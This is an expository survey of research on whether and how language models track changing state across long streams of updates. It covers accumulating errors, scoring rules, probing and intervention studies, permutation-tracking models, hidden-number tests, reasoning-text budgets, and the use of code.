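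Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning text before each reply were unaffected, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those replies, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but this works only when the latest total includes everything before it.

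A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the 400 records in a ledger without writing out any reasoning. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. In a second experiment, Serval raised the number in one of the model's replies by 10 at about step 100. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When every later message stated the true count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

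How reliably a model makes an update also depends on the surrounding text. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model still only had to add one.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, could compute MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. MD5 scrambles its input so thoroughly that one wrong digit early on almost always ruins the result. If each call independently had a 99% chance of being correct, all 196 would be correct in about 14% of runs (0.99^196).

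On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of them (62%) got it right. Another 71 runs produced none, because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers had abandoned. Counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. The implied error rate is about one in 400 calls if those runs are excluded and one in 120 if they are counted as failures, so the choice of runs affects the estimate more here than the choice of formula.

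The errors followed patterns. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64. The most common new error occurred when the model had to move the four numbers into new positions at the end of a round. To distinguish new errors from their consequences, Pai and Xian compared each run with a correct one, found the first difference and calculated what the fingerprint would have been if that had been the only mistake.

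Evidence from agents doing ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which 90.5% of a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, or the edit may have been difficult. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing how many mistakes the model would see.

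A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do far better than p^T predicts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, at each step a correct run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are correct after 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs are correct after 100 steps. Reaching 60% without recovery would require cutting the error rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

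These numbers are illustrative, and real agents may rarely recover so well. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. But the sample excludes runs that recovered, so we can't tell from it how often agents recover.

### Scoring a wrong answer

The correct final counts in the shelf stream are 52 on shelf A and 18 on shelf B. Suppose a model applies every update except the last and answers 47 and 18. Its *exact match* score is 0 because both counts must be right. The *share of entities correct* is 0.5 because one of the two counts is right. A *normalised distance* score, such as the one LEAPS uses for coins, divides the average error (2.5 here) by 100 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.975.

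| Answer (A, B) | What went wrong | Exact match | Share correct | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 18 | Missed the last addition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 25, 18 | Missed the first swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.865 |
| 40, 20 | Repeated the opening counts | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 23, 20 | Missed both swaps | 0 | 0 | 0.845 |
| 23, 47 | Missed the second swap | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Exact match gives the same score to a model that missed one addition and a model that read nothing. It also becomes stricter as the answer includes more shelves, so it can stay at zero while a model is still improving. But a high score is hard to get by guessing.

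Scoring the share of entities a model gets right gives partial credit, but it can include shelves that never changed. If only 20 of 200 shelves change, a model that copies the opening counts scores 90%. The score is more informative if it covers only shelves whose counts have changed and is reported alongside the number of completely correct answers.

The distance score gives credit for a near miss. However, the opening counts score better than three answers from models that followed most of the stream, and a model that missed both swaps scores better than one that missed only the second. The score also depends on the divisor. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 100 would raise the worst score in the table from 0.71 to 0.97.

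The same disagreement appears in tests of agents. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), several mid-ranking systems had average partial-credit scores 0.2 to 0.5 above the share of tasks they solved. Partial progress may be useful to someone who can finish the job, but a single wrong balance makes a ledger incorrect.

None of these rules shows when the error happened. Suppose a model writes out the counts after each of seven updates, and it misses the first addition but applies the other six updates correctly. All seven rows are then wrong, so scoring each row gives 0, while scoring each change separately gives 6/7.

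### Finding where accuracy is lost

Accuracy is easier to interpret when plotted against the number of relevant updates instead of tokens. If the model applies each update correctly with the same probability p, and nothing erases its mistakes, the logarithm of accuracy falls in a straight line with slope ln p. If the line bends downwards, the error rate is probably rising. If it levels off, later updates may be overwriting mistakes, or accuracy may have fallen to chance.

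A score at the end of the stream can't show when the errors occurred. A model that makes one error per 1,000 updates throughout will be right 37% of the time after 1,000 updates. A model that makes no errors in the first 900 updates and one per 100 after that will also be right 37% of the time. If we also test them at update 900, the first scores 41% and the second 100%.

These intermediate questions are best asked on separate copies of the stream, since a wrong reply left in the history can affect later ones. Asking about update 900 after the model has read all 1,000 also tests whether the model can recover a value that has since been replaced. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks about earlier states in this way.

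For each kind of error, Serval recommends plotting the error rate at each step among runs that have not yet made that kind of error. The share of error-free runs falls even when this rate is constant, so a decline in that share does not show that a model is getting worse.

A rising error rate also needs to be broken down by type of error. In the ledger task, the model also had to flag records it had seen before, and its error rate at this rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200. The increase came from missed records that were repeated after 150 or 300 steps, which could appear only later in the run, and from new records that the model mistook for old ones. The model missed records repeated after 5 or 40 steps no more often late in the run than early.

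## Whether models keep a running state internally

A model that keeps a running state as it reads can give the same answer as one that reconstructs the state only when asked, so researchers tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector of activations for each token. If the model keeps a running state, some of these vectors should contain the current state before the question arrives.

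### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from such a vector. To find out whether a model represents that a peach is in Box 1, a researcher collects vectors h from many texts, labels each one yes or no, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b

is positive for yes and negative for no. The researcher then tries the probe on new texts.

If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the fact in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the model could store the fact in another layer, at another token, or in a form that no weighted sum can read. Researchers also have to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a naive baseline.

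In an intervention, a researcher alters the model's activations and checks whether its answer changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one update, copies some vectors from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer now matches the first text. Another method erases only the direction that a probe has learned to read. A changed answer is evidence that the model was using that information, but it doesn't reveal the rest of the calculation. The altered activations may also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, compare their measurements with the pattern that each candidate algorithm should produce, and caution that a match is necessary but not sufficient evidence for the algorithm.

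### Text worlds and board games

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas probed two language models, T5 and BART, on texts that described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions for changing them. Each instruction drained a beaker, mixed its contents or poured from one beaker into another. The probe gave the correct state of about three-quarters of the beakers, which suggested that the models tracked the beakers' contents.

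Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed this result. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states in the test were the same as at the start. Many others were empty, which can be predicted from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker". These two easy types of case made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them. In the remaining 12.4%, the model had to combine the initial state with later changes, and the probe was right on only 3.1%.

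Board games provide better evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT model on Othello, in which one move can flip many discs. According to Kim and Schuster, the model could predict legal moves, and its predictions were tied to an internal representation of the board. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier shown that GPT-2 could learn to predict valid chess moves from the previous moves. In 2024, Karvonen reported emergent world models in language models that play chess. That same year, other researchers argued that the Othello model had learned a bag of heuristics, meaning many partial rules instead of one general method for updating the board.

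These models learned from compact records of moves in a single game. Kim and Schuster point out that, even if the models do represent the board, this doesn't show whether a language model can track changes described in ordinary sentences.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to prevent models from using the shortcuts they had found. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations. An operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves objects from one box to another. The text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 2 contains", which the model must complete.

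The program that generates the texts picks objects from 100 everyday nouns, such as "book", "rock" and "brain", and puts at most three in a box. Every operation that empties a box names what was in it, so no single line is enough to answer a question. Each text has a question about every box at the start and after each operation, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and nothing else.

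Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the queried box. When no operation affected it, the model can answer by copying the opening description. The original Llama model with seven billion parameters later scored 97.9% on these questions and 4.3% on the rest, so its overall average of 28.7% is misleading. The naive baseline is also fairly strong. It randomly chooses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the queried box.

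In the 2023 tests, only GPT-3.5, and not GPT-3 or Flan-T5, could do non-trivial tracking without further training. Kim and Schuster suggested that its training on large amounts of code explained its success, perhaps because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables' values. T5, a smaller model, learned to do some tracking after training on the task itself, even when the test used different objects or more operations.

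OpenAI had disclosed too little about its models to establish whether training on code improves entity tracking. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions given additional training on code. The extra training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it helped the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma much less. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, answered 64.9% of the non-trivial questions correctly.

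Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The code models had also trained for longer than the models they were built from. The comparison therefore supports a benefit from code but does not fully separate it from the effect of the amount of training.

The need for code and a large model may also be specific to this task, since following objects through numbered boxes may be a procedural exercise unlike ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests tracking in natural stories and finds that models do far better there than earlier work had reported. People were also far from perfect on the stories.

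### What a model computes before and after the question

Tang and colleagues looked inside models doing the boxes task, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the task slightly so that the text ended with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". Their main probes read the activations at the final "the", just before the model names the first object.

If the model had kept a running state, its activations at this point should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained 100 global probes, one per object, to identify which of the seven boxes held the object or whether it was in none. They also trained 100 local probes to identify only whether the object was in the queried box. They measured accuracy only on objects that the text mentions, so the probes got no credit for objects that never appear. In CodeLlama, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer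 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes' accuracy came near 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. The model thus represented the list of objects, but not which box held each one.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes do, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box. If a text mentions nine objects and the box holds one, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 89% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it (precision). Both scores are far from perfect, but much higher than they were earlier in the text.

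A transformer could also spread its running state over many tokens. After "Put the watch into Box 1", the activations at "1" might hold the new contents of Box 1, which the model could use to answer a later question. Tang and colleagues trained probes at these positions too, and in CodeLlama the probes had a recall of 29% and a precision of 13%. This makes a distributed running state less likely, but they probed only the last layer in this test. The model can't use that layer's output when it processes later tokens, so it would have to store the state in an earlier layer.

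The model might instead work through the relevant updates after the question, one layer at a time. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. But Tang and colleagues found that both became readable at about the same depth, as if the model had combined all the relevant updates at once.

This is good evidence against a running state in these models, but both often failed the task. Even excluding questions about empty boxes, which it handled especially badly, CodeLlama gave a complete correct answer only 12.6% of the time after one relevant operation. Llama-3.1-70B scored 29% after one relevant operation and 56% after two. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's score after one operation to 91%, but the global and local probes used prompts without examples, so we don't know whether it represents more of the world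 when it performs well.

### A removal that applies everywhere

Tang and colleagues then studied each operation separately. "Put" works much like retrieval, through a mechanism similar to the one the model uses for the opening description. Activations at the box's number bind the new object to that box. When the question is about that box, the model attends to the earlier mention of its number, finds the position of the object bound to it, and copies the object's name.

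"Remove" is harder to explain because the model has to avoid outputting a word that is in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the removed object. They compared texts with and without a removal, and the model was less likely to output the removed object, relative to the other objects, after a removal, even when the question was about a different box.

Probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box's number. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box's number did not. The model therefore represented which box the object had left but didn't use that information, which probes alone would not have shown.

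The tag effectively marks the jar as something to ignore, rather than recording that it is no longer in Box 2. This shortcut always works in the original task, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object and every removal names the right box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The failure rates in the table are the share of texts in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone. The repair rates are the share of those failures that disappeared after the researchers erased the tag in the best single layer.

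| Situation | Example | Failure rate, CodeLlama-13B | Failure rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

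The second situation is the clearest test, because in the first a reader might reasonably suspect the writer meant Box 3, and in the third CodeLlama's failures may have another cause. Even in texts with a single "put" and no removal, the model often listed either the original objects or the new one, but rarely both. This may be one reason erasing the tag repaired so few cases. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the model must also apply the removal and the return in the right order.

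Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when an object came back, so the larger model must have some way of letting a later "put" override the tag. Its 50% repair rate in that row is based on only about three failures. It still made many errors in the other two situations, which suggests that the shortcut weakens with size but doesn't disappear. Tang and colleagues also found signs of global removal in models that had not trained on code, including Mistral-7B.

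### Models trained to track permutations

Li and colleagues found much more systematic tracking in models trained to track state. They trained small language models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The five-object version is S5, the standard hard case. After every rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of all the objects.

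A transformer can't easily update a running state one step at a time. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the current and earlier tokens, so each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last. Tracking 100 rearrangements this way would take about 100 layers.

The *associative* method needs far fewer, because it combines neighbouring updates first. If a_t is the rearrangement at step t, the activations at step t and layer l hold the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements:

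h_{t,l} = h_{t−2^(l−1), l−1} · h_{t, l−1}.

Each layer combines the previous layer's results in pairs, so seven layers can cover 128 rearrangements. Until the last round of combining, the model holds the effect of a stretch of updates, not the order of the objects at any moment.

In the *parity-associative* method, the model first rules out half of the possible orders. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, so counting the odd ones shows whether the final order is an odd or even rearrangement of the original. The model then finds the correct order among the remaining half in roughly the same way as in the associative method.

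To tell these methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the original activations for the first few tokens at a chosen layer. If a model worked one step at a time, the effect of the first rearrangement would move one token further with each layer. If it used the associative method, the distance would double with each layer. Some models showed this doubling, while others showed the mixed pattern expected of the parity-associative method. Probing gave consistent results. Li and colleagues found no evidence that models worked one step at a time or composed the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers.

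The method a model learned depended on its architecture, on whether it had trained on ordinary text first, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Both methods were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Models that learned the associative method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the other models, the odd-or-even part of the answer stayed correct after the full answer had begun to fail.

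These models have the current state internally before any separate question about it arrives. But they don't keep a running state in the strict sense, because at each step they combine the earlier updates again, reusing partial results, instead of revising the previous state.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behaved differently because of how the boxes task is worded. The answer to a boxes question consists of words that appear in the text, and each operation names the objects it affects. A model can therefore collect the right names without working out the intermediate states, whereas the sequences of rearrangements contained no names to collect.

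Kim and Schuster had already created a version that could test this explanation. It includes the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which requires knowing what is in Box N. If the explanation is right, probes should find more intermediate states in texts with many such moves.

The two groups of models were also trained differently. Li and colleagues rewarded theirs for stating the whole order after every update, and a model that learns to predict legal Othello moves needs the board after every move. Predicting general text rarely requires knowing where seven objects are after each sentence. Tang and colleagues cite work suggesting that pretraining does not encourage models to learn information irrelevant to the immediate task. The difference in training may explain the contrast as well as the wording does, and no experiment has yet separated the two explanations. Li and colleagues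 leave open whether models use the methods they found for situations described in natural language.

### Reading backwards and holding an unwritten value

Researchers can also test for a running state without access to activations, which is the only option for most commercial models. One way is to make a running state difficult to keep and see whether scores fall. Yen and colleagues did this with the order book from LEAPS by listing the traders' actions from last to first, and scores barely changed.

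In the earlier example, a buyer wants 60 shares when 30 are on offer at 101 and 50 at 102. A forward reader can update the book after each line and ends with 20 shares on offer at 102. A backward reader sees the purchase, then the offer of 50, but can't tell how many of those 50 remain until the cheaper offer appears. Over thousands of actions, the backward reader must keep track of many such possibilities. A model that relied on a running state should therefore do worse when the stream is reversed, while the accuracy of one that gathers the relevant orders after seeing the question might barely change.

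The result therefore suggests reconstruction, but only where scores were high enough for a drop to be visible. On the longest texts, they were often too low. Many models also work through the actions in reasoning text, and they can start from the bottom of the list. In that case, the test shows little about what the model computes while reading.

The opposite approach is to make reconstruction impossible, as Mozer and colleagues did in the game where they asked Gemini to think of a number. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger tests of this kind on models mostly from 2024 and 2025.

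In the first, a model agrees to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and separate copies of the conversation then ask whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the number is fixed and the model is honest, the probabilities of a yes should add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

Huang and colleagues asked each question 200 times. Seven of the 17 models never said yes, so they denied every number they could have chosen. Among the other ten, the total ranged from almost zero to 1.195.

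A total near one doesn't prove that a model had chosen a number, since saying yes to each number 10% of the time would also produce it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. With nearly all randomness removed from its replies, this model said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to 6 in 8.5%. The test can't show whether the model had settled on 7 in advance or judged, on seeing the question, that 7 was a likely choice.

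In the second test, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The game ends when no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues then gave it the hidden object, the correct rankings of all the objects by size, weight and other properties, or both.

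| Information given to GPT-4o | Average number of questions before a contradiction | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 13.5% |
| Rankings | 55 | 3% |
| The object | 68 | 21% |
| The object and the rankings | 88 | 27.5% |

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in making 250 comparisons without a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is holding the object in mind, but their figures make this doubtful. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the text contained both the object and the rankings. If contradictions came at a constant rate, the share of games completed would imply one per 125 questions when the text contained neither and one per 194 when it contained both.

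The third test is closer to an update stream. The model is asked to think of four numbers, then duplicate the list, move numbers around, set one aside and discard others, as in a card trick. The last remaining number should equal the one set aside, whatever the original four were. Without reasoning text, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did best, succeeding in 26% of trials, and no other model exceeded 14%. With reasoning text, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time, but it could write the numbers down, so they were no longer hidden.

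Unlike the shelf stream, these tests also require the model to create a value before keeping it, because nothing in the conversation determines the hidden number. A model could fail at this and still keep a running count of shelf A, where the text gives the opening value and every change.

### Whether reconstruction counts as tracking

Reconstruction, or working out the state from earlier updates only when asked, counts as tracking under Yen and colleagues' formal definition, which allows any method that gives the correct final state. It suits a transformer, which still has the whole text available, and it avoids calculating the contents of 200 shelves when someone asks about one.

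Huang and colleagues reject this view. They describe current models as reactive, meaning that a model works out a consistent answer from the conversation so far instead of consulting a stored value. The work then grows with every earlier answer the model must stay consistent with, while checking a stored value takes only one comparison. They consider reasoning text and external memory useful workarounds but not a solution, and compare them to calculators, which have not stopped schools from testing arithmetic. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* likewise contrasts the boxes task with the updating that people do as they read.

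Tang and colleagues find a running state appealing because it would give immediate access to the contents of any box. But they ask whether models should leave tracking to an external tool.

If a model correctly answers a single question about a text still in its context, it makes no difference whether it kept a running state or reconstructed the state when asked. The difference matters when there are many questions or when the early updates are no longer available. Even then, correctly reconstructing the state can still count as tracking it.

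The global removal tag is a better reason for doubt. A model that reconstructed Box 3 by applying the relevant operations in order would leave the pill there after someone removed a different pill from Box 0. CodeLlama often failed to leave it there. Its shortcut ignored which box the removal applied to, although it was adequate for the original test. A running state built with the same shortcut would contain the same error. A test of final answers can expose this error if its streams include duplicate objects, removals that fail and objects that return.

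## Reasoning text, scratchpads and code

A transformer that must answer immediately passes the text through its layers only once. If it may write before answering, it can work through the updates one at a time. Researchers call these written steps reasoning text, chain of thought or a scratchpad. A model with tools can also write a program and have a computer run it. Either method can raise a model's accuracy on the same stream from near zero to nearly 100%.

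### What a written step adds

Suppose a model writes "A 55, B 20" after the first update in the shelf stream. It then needs only that line and the second update to write the next line. Every later step is just as small, and after the last update the model can copy the answer from the line it has just written.

Writing also gives the model more computation. A transformer with 50 layers can apply at most 50 layers in sequence to produce one token. Each token it writes is then fed back in as input and passes through all 50 layers again, which Mozer and colleagues describe as sending signals from deep layers to shallow ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that the model's depth limits the number of serial computations when it writes nothing, and that writing T steps raises that number to T.

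*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how many steps a transformer needs for a text of n tokens.

| Written steps | Example for n = 10,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 13 | At most problems that need logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | 10,000 | Tracking in any finite system, including S5 |
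| Polynomial in n | 100 million (n²) | With enough steps, any problem solvable in polynomial time |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. A linear number of steps removes the one-pass limit on swaps, so the reasoning text has to grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model reads the state it wrote last, finds the next update and writes the new state. Finding the next update is the difficult part, because attention computes averages. A count of 4 appears as 0.4 at the tenth token and as 0.08 at the fiftieth, so the two don't match. They pair each average with the average for a count of one, giving (0.4, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.02). Both pairs point in the same direction as (4, 1), so they become identical when the model rescales them to the same length.

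This proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* shows that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state by writing out steps. The trained model can handle much longer streams than those it was trained on when the state is a counter that wraps around, but it generalises poorly to longer streams when the updates are arbitrary rearrangements of a set of objects.

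Each written line must contain everything that later updates may need. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested this requirement on chains of operations. In the full format, each step recorded its input, its output and the operations still to come. Results from removing the inputs and the remaining operations supported the paper's theoretical claim that every intermediate state must be complete.

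*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* measured how much written reasoning helps a model track permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 3 of 100 two-update streams correctly, typically repeating the latest update as if it were the state. With written steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly. It also solved every stream of 8, 16 and 32 updates, writing about 240 tokens per update. At 256 updates, only one of four runs was correct throughout. No run reached its output limit, so the failures came from mistakes in the model's working.

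### Ten updates with older models

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 or earlier on streams of up to ten updates. They used three tasks:

- In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model must say whether one of them is now to the left or right of another.
- In Hands, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and they swap what they hold.
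- In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off, and the model must say whether the light in one room is on.

Each task had 50 streams, with a question after every update. The table gives average accuracy over one to ten updates, first without and then with an instruction to write out the reasoning.

| Model | LinearWorld | Hands | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48% → 53% | 36% → 42% | 49% → 62% |
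| Mixtral | 49% → 52% | 38% → 42% | 49% → 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% → 82% | 42% → 80% | 82% → 98% |
| Initial state only | 50% | 34% | 50% |

Nearly all the models answered almost perfectly before the first update, so they could interpret the questions. The instruction helped Llama 3 70B the most. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral stayed close to the naive baseline on both swapping tasks even when they wrote out their reasoning.

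Lights may have been easier because each switch sets certain lights to on or off rather than toggling them, so the last relevant press determines the answer. The solved example in each prompt may also have mattered. The one for Lights went through the switch presses one by one, while those for the two swapping tasks went straight to the final positions and so didn't show the model how to write down intermediate states.

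GPT-4o scored at least 98% on all three tasks with or without the instruction, but it probably wrote out steps in both conditions. The correlation between the length of its replies and the number of updates was 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it, compared with 0.35 and 0.79 for Llama 3 70B. Leaving out the instruction to reason therefore doesn't ensure that a model answers without writing out steps.

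In a variant of LinearWorld, people moved left or right by a given number of units instead of swapping. The models did better on this version, although it required arithmetic. Rezaee and colleagues found that the models collected all the moves for one person and added them up separately, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, which isn't possible with swaps.

### When the reasoning runs out of room

A model can write out ten updates in a few lines, but ten thousand may take more tokens than it is allowed to produce. In LEAPS, Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models about 16,000 tokens beyond what the answer required and told them to finish within that limit. They also tested several of the base models that developers had trained into these reasoning models, giving them only enough tokens for an answer. The table shows average z-scores on the six state-tracking tasks.

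| Model | 8K text | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, base | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 0.11 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, reasoning | 0.05 | −0.78 | −0.91 | −0.99 | −1.06 |

Reasoning clearly helped the Qwen model on the shortest texts, but at 16,000 tokens it scored below its base version. A model that copies out every update needs roughly as many tokens as the stream, and at that length the stream was about as long as the token budget. The scores average over six tasks, so this may not fully explain the drop, but it fits the transcripts, in which many models worked through all the operations one by one until their budget ran out.

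One Qwen transcript from the cups task, with 128,000 tokens of input text, ends partway through line 817 of a numbered list of swaps. If the list took up the whole output budget, each line used about 20 tokens. At that rate, the full list of about 10,700 swaps would have needed more than 200,000 tokens, even though only about 107 swaps involved the table in the question.

Even as a terse list, restating 10,000 updates at 10 tokens each takes 100,000 tokens. If the model first picks out the 1% that are relevant, restating those 100 updates takes only about 1,000 tokens. Writing the positions of all three balls after each of those swaps might double or triple that, but the total would still fit easily into a 16,000-token budget.

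Filtering can also fail, because the model must find the relevant lines without writing the others down. If it has a 99% chance of noticing each relevant line, it finds all 107 only about a third of the time (0.99^107 ≈ 0.34). Filtering is also harder in the shelf stream than in the cups task, because updates to one shelf can affect the other.

Yen and colleagues also varied the budget from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Doubling it to 16,000 sometimes raised scores, but doubling it again added little. They conclude that more thinking is not enough to solve LEAPS. This is true of the budgets they tried, but at 20 tokens per line, 32,000 tokens cover only 1,600 swaps. A model that lists everything would fail on the longest texts with any of these budgets. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' failure to filter than of what a much larger budget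 could achieve.

Reasoning text also comes too late to help the model while it reads the updates. Zou and Tang addressed this by having models read the text a second time, with their earlier reasoning placed either before or after it. Placing the reasoning first gave a higher score in 26 of 27 comparisons. On one GraphWalks task, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave exact answers 29.2% of the time on the first reading, 43.0% with the reasoning after the text and 81.8% with it before. GraphWalks describes a fixed network, so we don't know whether update streams would benefit as much. The method also requires the model to process the whole text again, together with the reasoning from five earlier attempts.

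### Letting a program keep the state

A short program can solve any cleanly formatted stream. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* used documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, with every swap described in the same sentence form. A few lines of code that found the two names in each line by pattern matching and applied the swaps solved all 15 documents, taking a median of about a quarter of a millisecond for a document with 1,000 swaps.

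For this reason, Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code. They wanted to test what models can do with their own internal representations, which they say many less structured applications require.

A low score without tools may matter little to users if the deployed agent can write a script that replays a ledger correctly. But a script needs updates it can parse, and many real updates arrive in emails, comments and conversations that someone must interpret first.

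Both sides can point to evidence from 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested models on the same kinds of StateBench problem in several ways. In the first, the model reasoned alone, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. In the second, it only listed the updates in a standard form, and an outside program applied them. In the third, it could write and run its own code. Each row covers 30 problems, with texts of about 32,000 tokens for Opus and Sol and 16,000 for Luna.

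| Model and level | Reasoning alone | Cut off by the limit | Correct among finished answers | Listing plus outside program | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, soluble | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | 29 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general finite | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, soluble | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general finite | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, soluble | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 | 25 |
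| GPT-6 Luna, general finite | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 29 | 24 |

GPT-6 Sol went from almost no correct answers to at least 25 out of 30 when it could run code. Its failures without code aren't explained by the limit on its reasoning, since it usually finished well below that limit. Quadrupling the limit and setting the reasoning effort to high raised its scores only to 4 and 1.

Opus, by contrast, was right on every soluble stream it finished, so its score of 17 out of 30 reflects the output limit rather than a failure to track the state. Similar limits could explain some of the decline that Ai2 found in frontier models on long StateBench problems.

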